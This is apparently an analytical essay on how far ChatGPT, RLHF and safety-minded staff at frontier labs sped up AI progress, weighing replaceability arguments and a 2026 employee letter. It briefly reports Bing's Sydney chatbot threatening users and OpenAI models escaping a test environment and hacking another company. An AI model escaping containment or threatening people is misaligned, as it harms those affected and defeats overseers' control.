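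Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled, and estimated in the comments that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He thought it had done this by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he saw as the only big difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano asked how much of all AI investment one product could account for. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that new products accounted for about half of this variation. New products would then account for $50–125 billion, and his $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount.

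Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He was happy to accept the $10 billion figure on that definition, since it was only 2–5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

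Habryka replied that this money would go much more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks, but Habryka's total was eight to sixteen. The remaining five or six weeks come from his other two reasons: a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and his view that the new money would attract more money.

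The two therefore disagreed mainly about the catalytic effect. Christiano suggested that new people entering the field might matter more than the change in timelines. Habryka also worried about the number of competitors, and he thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs and would make regulation harder. Another commenter pointed out that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

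They disagreed much more about RLHF itself. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies a speed-up of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT without RLHF would have had a very similar effect, which implies a speed-up close to zero. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, or about four days at 0.3%.

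*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that small early steps can have large effects later because AI progress is roughly exponential. It also warned that the small speed-ups would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did. The second point is fair. The first is true of how capable AI is on a given date, but a one-week speed-up still brings each milestone only a week sooner, unless the early step attracts further effort.

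The physicist Michael Nielsen made the same charge two years after the exchange, arguing in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

### Would imitation have worked as well?

Christiano's low estimate for RLHF depends on whether OpenAI could have built a similar chatbot by training a model to imitate good conversations. Ouyang and colleagues ran the best direct test when they compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had received only supervised training. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 73% of the time, and to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time.

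On the reward model's scale, the 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points and the 73% to a lead of 1.01. RLHF would then account for nearly 60% of the improvement over GPT-3, and supervised training for the rest. This is close to Habryka's "at least half", but the comparison favours RLHF in two ways. First, InstructGPT learned from the rankings as well as from the written answers, whereas a lab without RLHF could have spent the rankings money on more written answers. Second, when the user first showed GPT-3 a few examples, its answers lost to InstructGPT's 71% of the time instead of 85%.

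The evidence from OpenAI's commercial models is less clear. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on human-written answers and the model's own best-rated answers. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, using RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter found the older model unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. But OpenAI may also have used different data or other improvements for the newer model. And text-davinci-002 was already trained using people's ratings of its answers, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have built without human feedback.

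Microsoft then seemed to test how a chatbot would do without RLHF. In February 2023 it released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that sometimes called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. Microsoft later revealed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so a weak underlying model wasn't the problem.

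But Sydney may have been badly trained. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had RLHF either. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to provoke it. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

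One commenter suggested that RLHF makes good answers only slightly better but prevents many more bad ones, which matters a lot to a company with a reputation to protect. InstructGPT's results only partly support this. It invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a supplied text. But in a test for toxic language, the model with only supervised training was the least toxic, possibly because it gave very short or garbled answers.

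The example of Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, seems to support Christiano's view. The chatbots impressed people, and they apparently relied on prompts and on training with role-play dialogue. But the underlying models may also have been trained with RLHF, and mistakes matter less in role-play than in an assistant's answers.

Christiano also thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. Without RLHF, OpenAI could probably still have released a popular chatbot, but it would have been less helpful and more likely to embarrass the company.

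### Would John Schulman's team have built it anyway?

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good without him. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialize AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things, but neither he nor Habryka quoted Schulman.

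Schulman's earlier work supports Christiano's view of his ability. Schulman was the lead inventor of PPO, the algorithm used in the last stage of RLHF, and of the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots in 2017. He also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Habryka has a point about motives, since Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and said he wanted to focus more on alignment, but that doesn't show he would have given up a promising product in 2022.

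The basic idea was available to others. Christiano and colleagues cite research from as early as 2011 on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as a 2012 paper by Riad Akrour and colleagues. Their main contribution was making that approach work with modern neural networks. Other groups had applied human feedback to translation by 2018 and to dialogue by 2019. RLHF didn't require risking money on a huge training run, as GPT-3 did, so any lab with a good language model could have afforded it.

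Even so, hardly anyone outside the safety-minded circle had used RLHF for a general chatbot by 2022. Habryka said that no lab except Anthropic, which had many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF system. But DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, was one of Sparrow's senior authors, so Sparrow wasn't independent of that circle either.

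Other labs might have ignored RLHF because they thought it wouldn't pay, then adopted it within months once chatbots became big business, as Christiano expected. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3. Such techniques needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had thought by waiting for others to develop RLHF.

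### The investment boom, seen from 2026

The exchange took place before anyone could see how large the boom would be. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after Reuters reported a web traffic company's estimate that it had about 100 million monthly users. The programmer Simon Willison (2023, in *19th February 2023*) put more trust in a New York Times report of more than 30 million users.

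Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI alone was worth an estimated $10 billion over several years, according to TechSpot. That equals Habryka's whole estimate, but the investment can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. According to newspaper reports, the two companies were already discussing a further investment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported roughly $150 billion in capital spending in 2023, about the same as in 2022. That total covers everything from warehouses to computers, so Habryka's guess that large companies were putting $100–400 billion into AI was probably too high. One commenter said so at the time and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. The four companies expect to spend $725 billion in 2026, nearly five times the 2023 total, and most of the increase is for AI.

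Christiano's method makes ChatGPT more important if total AI investment in 2023 was lower than he assumed. If the world invested $100 billion in AI that year, $10 billion was 10% of the total instead of 2–5%, and his estimate of one to two weeks would rise to about four weeks.

The shift model can convert each estimate into today's spending. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that spending grows by 84% a year and that the field would have made up half of any delay.

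| Estimate of ChatGPT's effect | Speed-up | Lasting rise in spending it requires | Rise in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, from the $10 billion | 1–2 weeks | 2–5% | $17–33 billion |
| Christiano, if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 2–10% | $17–65 billion |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 21–45% | $124–226 billion |

The percentages in the top row match the ones Christiano started from, so his conversion into weeks was reasonable if the extra investment lasted. Habryka's estimate requires less money than the table shows if he was right that the money went more directly to AGI. If each dollar counted three times as much, $41–75 billion would be enough.

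The four companies now spend $10 billion about every five days, so a one-off $10 billion was probably too low an estimate of ChatGPT's lasting effect. This makes Habryka's view somewhat more plausible. But we can't tell from the size of the boom how much of it ChatGPT caused, because better models and growing sales would eventually have attracted investors without it.

Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't shown people what language models could do, GPT-4 probably would have. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the whole boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4, and the field had then made up half the delay, ChatGPT brought AI progress forward by about seven weeks. If only half of the later growth depended on a popular chatbot, the figure is a little under four weeks, near the top of Christiano's range. The figure would be higher if GPT-4 had also failed to catch the public's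 attention.

RLHF's share is smaller, because a chatbot without it might have succeeded anyway. If there was an even chance that such a chatbot would have failed, RLHF accounts for about two to four weeks. If there was also an even chance that Schulman or someone else would have developed the method in time, the safety researchers' contribution falls to between one and two weeks.

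## What does one safety-minded person change by joining a frontier lab?

Paul Christiano and his colleagues were a handful of people at a small lab, developing a method that hardly anyone else used. Most safety-minded people who have joined frontier labs since then have been among hundreds or thousands of staff. On a simple calculation, a year of such a person's work brings AI progress forward by between a few minutes and a few hours. The effect can be much larger for the few who start a lab or change what it does.

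### What happens when someone turns a job down

Suppose a lab's first choice for a research job is Ana, who would do 1.2 times as much as an average researcher. If she says no, the lab hires Ben, who is average. The lab therefore gains only 0.2 of a researcher by getting Ana. This is the simplest version of the replacement argument for workers, and it leaves out what the two of them would do otherwise. If *A* is how much Ana's work advances AI and *B* is how much Ben's does, then

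$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{lab}} - B_{\text{lab}}) + (B_{\text{elsewhere}} - A_{\text{elsewhere}})$$

Suppose a lab would hire Ben if Ana turned the job down, and Ana does 1.2 times as much research as Ben. If Ana would otherwise have worked outside AI, and Ben goes back to teaching physics when she takes the job, AI research gains 0.2 of a researcher. If Ben instead fills a post at a rival lab that would have stayed empty, AI research gains 1.2 researchers. If Ana would otherwise have taken that rival post herself, the two have swapped labs and AI research gains nothing.

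Ben may also take a job from a third person, who then takes one from a fourth. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012) calls this the "Iteration Effect" and criticizes analyses that stop at the first replacement. Todd wrote the paper as a thesis around the time he co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

Nobody can follow such a chain to its end, so economists look at total employment instead. One more willing worker pushes pay down slightly. Employers then create some extra jobs, and some other workers leave for different fields. If *ε*<sub>D</sub> measures how strongly employers respond to pay and *ε*<sub>S</sub> how strongly workers do, the share of the new worker's labour that is really additional is

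$$\text{additionality} = \frac{\varepsilon_D}{\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_S}$$

Todd thinks one extra worker in a typical job market creates between 0.2 and 0.8 extra jobs. The figure is 0.2 when workers respond to pay four times as strongly as employers do, and 0.8 when employers respond four times as strongly as workers.

Todd gave that range in a comment on the blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, where Ben Kuhn argues that new hires at some firms don't take anyone's place. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires everyone it finds who is good enough. The additionality of joining such a firm is 1. Christiano, who had written his own analysis of replaceability, replied that firms raise their standards as more people enter an industry, which cancels part of the newcomer's effect.

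### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

An early 80,000 Hours post, *The replaceability effect*, asks whether someone who plans to give away half their salary can ethically become an investment banker if banking does harm. Banks have plenty of applicants, so somebody else would take the job, and that person would probably care less about ethics and give far less to charity. The post concludes that the harm of taking the job is smaller than it first appears, but still real. It also dismisses the worry that taking the job signals approval of the industry, because one person's career choice sways hardly anyone. That assumption is fair for a junior banker but less safe for someone like Wei Dai, whose endorsement Anthropic may have wanted.

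MacAskill (2013) soon brought the idea into academic philosophy with *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. But readers were drawing stronger conclusions than 80,000 Hours intended, and in 2015 Todd apologized for his part in that. In the charity's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes implied that a worker's direct impact is close to zero, and had used this to partly defend harmful jobs. He now thought people should seldom ignore the harm they do directly. The argument proves only that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, so the true impact of a very harmful job can still be large.

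Todd gave practical reasons to doubt that the true impact is much smaller. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and its first choice may be much better than its second. He also worried that the idea had put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours' current advice is that being replaceable does not excuse doing harmful work at an AI lab. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. If so, additionality at a lab is probably nearer 0.8 than 0.2.

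*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) concludes that "it's complicated". It suggests that people avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, but allows exceptions. The charity revised the article in 2024 because it had become more concerned about working at these companies after events over the previous year, such as Sam Altman's removal and return at OpenAI and the departure of several senior safety staff.

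The charity isn't a neutral adviser. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that funder, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article discloses the marriage and her shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### One year's work, in minutes

Suppose that 1,000 comparable researchers are working towards some milestone. Suppose also that 1% more researchers would produce 0.25% more progress, which is near the top of the range implied by the cautious estimates discussed earlier. If one more average researcher joins for a year and additionality is 0.2, the speed-up is

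$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 1\ \text{year} \approx 26\ \text{minutes}$$

Someone worth 100 average researchers would bring progress forward by 100 times as much, or just under two days.

The 26-minute estimate is small mainly because the researcher is one person among a thousand, and less because someone else would have taken the job. Even if nobody would have, the estimate would be only 2 hours and 11 minutes. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours makes the same point about NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had roughly 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more would have added 1/6,000 to the total. The adviser said that this reasoning doesn't cover large actors such as labs and major funders, and 80,000 Hours is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical work.

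The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Speed-up from one year's work |
|---|---|
| 5,000 comparable researchers | 5 minutes |
| No change | 26 minutes |
| Additionality of 0.8 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 100 comparable researchers | 4.4 hours |
| No replacement, and 1% more researchers give 0.7% more progress | 6.1 hours |
| Someone worth 100 researchers, additionality 0.2 | 1.8 days |
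| Someone worth 100 researchers, whose place an average researcher takes | 9 days |

The last two rows describe the same person, and the longer figure seems more realistic. An additionality of 0.2 means that, without this person, the rest of the job market would make up for 80 of the 100 researchers' worth of work. But if people that good are rare, the lab would have to hire someone ordinary instead and would lose nearly all of the contribution. Exceptional ability therefore raises both the amount of work and the share of it that nobody else would have done.

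The number of comparable researchers matters just as much. OpenAI had 113 employees in 2018, so the row with 100 researchers is a reasonable guide to milestones a small team reached then. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of them presumably weren't researchers, but if a fifth were, a year of work by an ordinary newcomer brought a milestone forward by about five minutes.

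None of these changes brings an ordinary hire's effect close to a month. To save a month in a year, someone would have to do the work of about a third of the 1,000 researchers, and no replacement could have done it instead. The estimate of three to six months for Dario Amodei's circle at OpenAI is much higher because it assumes they persuaded the lab to bet on scale, a kind of influence the calculation above leaves out. A hire who brings a neglected idea to a lab or attracts ten colleagues could also have a far larger effect than their hours of work would suggest.

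### What happens when an important person disappears

The best evidence on who can be replaced comes from sudden deaths, because they remove people for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and didn't recover.

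But a field may recover even when a scientist's collaborators don't. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at 452 star scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less in the star's field afterwards, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had apparently been keeping some people out, perhaps without trying to.

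Inventors are a closer match to lab staff, since most of them work in companies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study inventors whose co-inventor had died. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were down by 15% and their earnings by 4%. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, which suggests that some of a person's value lies in working with particular colleagues. Anthropic's founders took a close-knit team with them when they left OpenAI.

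The largest effects come from founders. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) examined more than 500 Norwegian companies whose founders had died. Their sales fell by about 60% on average compared with similar companies.

Even ordinary workers aren't perfectly replaceable. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths at German firms. The surviving colleagues' wages rose on average, though the effect was fairly small. Wages wouldn't have risen if firms could easily hire an equivalent worker from outside.

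These studies suggest that a founder or the leader of a close team is much harder to replace than an ordinary hire, at least for their own organization. They probably overstate the effect of turning down a job, because a death also leaves behind half-finished projects and colleagues who relied on the person. Someone who refuses one lab can also go to another, so the field may not lose anything.

### Capabilities jobs, safety jobs and the ones in between

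So far the calculation has assumed that the new hire works on capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, most jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales, recruitment and communications, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. It thinks training larger models on more data speeds up progress the most. Fine-tuning a finished model or building an application on it contributes less directly, though the revenue can pay for the next model.

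Safety jobs include research on making models do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and security work to prevent model theft. Someone in one of these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The charity guesses that securing a powerful system helps no matter who owns it, whereas communications work does good only if the company does.

Many jobs at labs serve both safety and commercial goals, because customers also want much of what safety researchers want. RLHF is the best-known example. Another is building filters that block attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, which also protect a company's customers from embarrassment. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it would be in labs' own interest to move more resources into alignment and safety. He expects that AI would then spread further and sell better, even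 if raw capabilities improved a little more slowly.

Safety staff can even have more influence on a release date than capabilities staff. For example, the length of Anthropic's current pause on general releases depends on how soon it gets better at detecting misuse. If 50 engineers needed 100 days to solve that problem, a 51st would finish it about two days sooner, and the next model could come out two days earlier. This assumes that the work divides neatly, which it rarely does, and moving one company's release may have little effect on the field. But two days is over 100 times the 26 minutes from the earlier example. Whether the extra engineer reduces risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have waited until the problem was solved, the engineer shortened the wait, but if it would have released the model anyway, the engineer made the release safer.

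A job can also change after someone accepts it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles, and it advises employees to watch for this.

### If the worried people stayed away

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for about seven years, left for Anthropic in late 2025 and published his reasons. He joined to help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow, even though he puts at least a 10% probability on technology like Anthropic's destroying humanity's future. He also thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

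He joined because he thinks a frontier lab is better placed than outsiders to study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and set an example for other companies. He believes the good Anthropic does this way outweighs its part in speeding up the race, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He also argues that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, his job there could still be worth doing.

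Today's AI industry looks worse to Carlsmith when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he cautions that the thought experiment has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or made its models better. Others might have joined governments or universities. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent, and thinks this is one way the thought experiment could mislead. The comparison is therefore between two ways of distributing the same few thousand people, and no one, including Carlsmith, has worked it out in detail.

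Karnofsky made a stronger claim in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, after joining Anthropic. He expected that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work, the result would be only "a slight slowing down", because the remaining companies want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. All else equal, he would like AI to progress more slowly, but he thought losing careful people would do more harm than the small delay would do good.

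Karnofsky has acknowledged an obvious interest in this conclusion, because his marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic. He also thinks that nobody would see him as independent anywhere because of that stake, which rules out the main advantage of working at a non-profit. But he conceded that the delay would happen because a number of talented people work on capabilities out of concern for safety. So by his own account, safety-minded staff do speed up AI, and the dispute is about how much.

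His argument also depends on what the other companies want. He thought that many of the people in the AI race don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew. He therefore rejected the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would prefer to slow down but none dares to do so alone. He agreed that if that description were right, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong.

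A year later, more AI staff were publicly describing the race in the terms Karnofsky had rejected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow but that no lab could risk going first. This somewhat weakens Karnofsky's view but doesn't refute it, because a few determined companies would be enough to keep the race going.

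### What a lab does to the people who join it

The most direct argument against joining is that employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing. Carlsmith accepts this as a first approximation. If a company makes the world more dangerous, its average employee does too, and someone who expects to be an exception needs a specific reason to think so. He thinks some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies have such a reason.

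*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a more skeptical post on the EA Forum, argues that one more researcher probably won't improve a lab's odds of making superhuman AI safe, partly because labs spend most of their resources on building it. It also warns that a researcher who has a useful idea about alignment may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere. These arguments have some merit, but if one person is too small a part of a lab to make it much safer, then one person in an ordinary role is also too small a part to speed it up much.

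Someone who joins a lab also leaves or turns down another job. In the formula for Ana and Ben, that job could have advanced safety instead of capabilities, and the loss can outweigh anything the person does at the lab. That loss has probably grown, because government institutes, non-profits and university groups now offer many more safety jobs. They also find it harder to hire because they can't match the labs' pay, so a good candidate who turns them down may be harder to replace than one who turns down a lab.

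Pay can also affect what people are willing to say and think. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing employees promise not to criticize it or mention that the promise existed. Labs usually pay partly in shares, which lose value if the company slows down for safety. One critic asked Carlsmith why someone who helps decide how Claude should behave would accept shares at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for himself and his family, and to reconsider later.

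Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares barely affected his judgement, and that wanting to keep a good job and get on with colleagues influenced him far more. A reader objected that people often don't notice what sways them. Carlsmith expects to work among people less worried about misaligned AI than he is, and intends to keep talking to outsiders. As the employee's remark shows, giving up the shares would remove only one of the pressures on him.

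### When Claude does more of the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough, because people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It doesn't mean that Claude supplies 26% of the labour, but if Claude did, and could replace people freely, 1,000 researchers would make up only 74% of the workforce. A year of one person's work would be worth 19 minutes instead of 26.

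AI models are taking over some of the tasks that labs used to give to junior staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later.

People could also become more important, because the tasks left to them would limit how fast everything else could move. If AI did 80% of a project instantly, the project would take a fifth as long, and all of the remaining time would be human work. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it has already appeared at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If progress depended entirely on people, so that 1% more of them meant 1% more progress, the year's work in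 the example would be worth 1 hour and 45 minutes.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a scenario in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while still deciding the direction. Each of them would produce far more than a researcher does now, but so would everyone else, and a person's effect on the date of a milestone depends on their share of the total work. That share would rise if labs needed fewer people. With 100 researchers instead of 1,000, one researcher's year of work would shift the date by 4.4 hours, and it would matter more which people the lab employed.

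Staff may also lose influence if labs come to need fewer people to run their research, because resignations would then be less of a threat. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon", though it doesn't explain why.

### What the 2026 letter shows about influence from inside

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that work. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

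A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories include Carlsmith, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reproduces a count based on LinkedIn in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He notes that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

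The letter is evidence that safety-minded people inside labs can do something outsiders can't. Politicians and journalists may discount a warning from campaigners, but a warning from people who build the systems and make money from them is harder to dismiss. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. The letter let each lab's staff see how many people at rival labs shared their worry.

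The letter is weaker evidence that employees can change what their own company does. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI. Its staff who signed were backing their employer's position, and its chief executive signed too. OpenAI also endorsed the letter. The letter asked little of the companies, since it called on the government to prepare tools and did not call on any lab to slow down immediately. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that its vagueness was deliberate and had allowed so many people to sign.

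Later events don't settle the question. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the pause to the hacking incident. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. Worried staff may have contributed to Anthropic's later training delay, but the company's leaders had also called for a slower pace.

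If the letter eventually slowed the whole field by one month, and the 1,224 people who had signed by the next day shared the credit equally, each would have delayed progress by about 35 minutes. That would cancel roughly 16 months of work by the average researcher in the earlier calculation. If the chance of such a slowdown was only 10%, each signer's expected delay would cancel about seven weeks of that work. Most signatures probably counted for less than an equal share, since the letter would have had the same effect with one name fewer, while Amodei's and Pachocki's counted for more.

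## How large do the estimates of the total effect come out?

Guesses about how much safety-minded people and money together sped up AI range from about zero to 40 years. Much of that spread comes from differences in whether people are considering one product or the whole movement, and whether they are estimating the effect on the date of the first popular chatbot or of AGI. Most guesses about the whole movement's effect on AGI fall between zero and five years.

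### The thread about the Lightcone offices

The largest figures come from a discussion in March 2023, when Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, closed a Berkeley office that 500 to 600 people had used. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces the internal messages explaining the closure. Oliver Habryka had come to doubt that the people the office served were doing good. He thought that effective altruists and rationalists (the overlapping community around LessWrong) had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had produced "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

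He reasoned that people worried about AGI had produced a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it. They also seemed better at advancing it than the average AI researcher, perhaps because they thought about it all day. He acknowledged that the movement might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas. That would weaken his case, since some of them would have gone into AI without being worried about it.

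Habryka didn't say how large "quite large" was. One reader, who thought from an earlier conversation that he might mean more than a decade, asked him about it. The reply in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, presumably from Habryka since the question was put to him, called an average of a decade "quite extreme" and gave about a 3% chance of a speed-up longer than that. Another participant, who was very angry about what had happened, put the average at around five years but didn't explain the figure. A third, who had helped to revive LessWrong, was surprised to hear numbers as low as five, having assumed that people were thinking of 10 to 40 years.

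A 3% chance of more than a decade is compatible with quite a small average. Suppose someone's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of multiples, which suits a quantity that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If *σ* is the spread of the logarithm, then

$$\text{median} = \frac{10\ \text{years}}{e^{1.88\sigma}}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

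With *σ* at 1, the median speed-up is about 18 months and the mean is two and a half years. A mean of five years fits the same 3% if *σ* is about 0.41, but anyone who believed this would have to be 95% sure that the speed-up was more than 2.3 years. I doubt anyone should be that sure.

### Why not ten to forty years?

The main argument against a speed-up of decades is that hardware kept getting cheaper. One person in the thread argued that, unless chips had stopped improving, the experiments of 2023 would have become cheap enough within a decade for someone to try. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in 2020. If better chips alone halved the cost every two and a half years, the same run would cost $750,000 by 2030, which a small start-up could afford.

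The reader who had questioned Habryka went further, expecting that even if the movement gave AGI research a ten-year head start, a world without it would reach AGI less than four years after ours. The reader had once worked on fringe AI projects for fun and thought that, without the movement, they would almost certainly have noticed the opportunity themselves. They expected progress from then on to be faster than it was here, because of a hardware overhang of one or two extra generations of chips.

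In the shift model, starting ten years later delays AGI by less than four years only if the field makes up more than 60% of the lost time. The growth rates of computing power and algorithms suggested that it would make up 42% to 60%, which would delay AGI by four to six years. The 48-month limit is therefore at the optimistic end but not unreasonable.

By the same calculation, the movement could have brought AGI forward by five years only if it moved the whole curve of investment and research forward by nine to thirteen years. Without the movement, the equivalent of ChatGPT would have appeared between 2031 and 2035. That is hard to believe, because Google already had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. A speed-up of 40 years would require a shift of roughly 70 to 100 years, so anyone who believes in a speed-up that large must think the catch-up model is wrong altogether.

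It could be wrong if AGI depends on a series of ideas that hardly anyone would have looked for. The discussion of *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* includes roughly this argument. According to that argument, believers in AGI were still driving most of the progress towards it, rather than ordinary commercial or military competition, and no major organization outside those three labs was following a solid plan. On this view, if the three had closed, perhaps nobody would have picked up their vision, as sometimes happens with great start-up ideas.

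This was more plausible soon after ChatGPT than it is now, when Meta, Elon Musk's AI company and several Chinese firms are competing at or near the frontier. Their arrival doesn't refute it, since they could all be following the believers. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI more than anyone. But one participant in the Lightcone thread listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. Together they did much of the work that led to modern AI. They would still have needed funding, though, and Hassabis found a funder, Peter Thiel, at Yudkowsky's conference.

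An EA Forum commenter suggested, as an illustration only, that if Yudkowsky hadn't started thinking about AGI, someone less concerned with safety might have done so three to five years later. If half of that delay were later made up, Yudkowsky's earlier start would have brought AGI forward by about 18 to 30 months.

### OpenAI and its safety-minded staff

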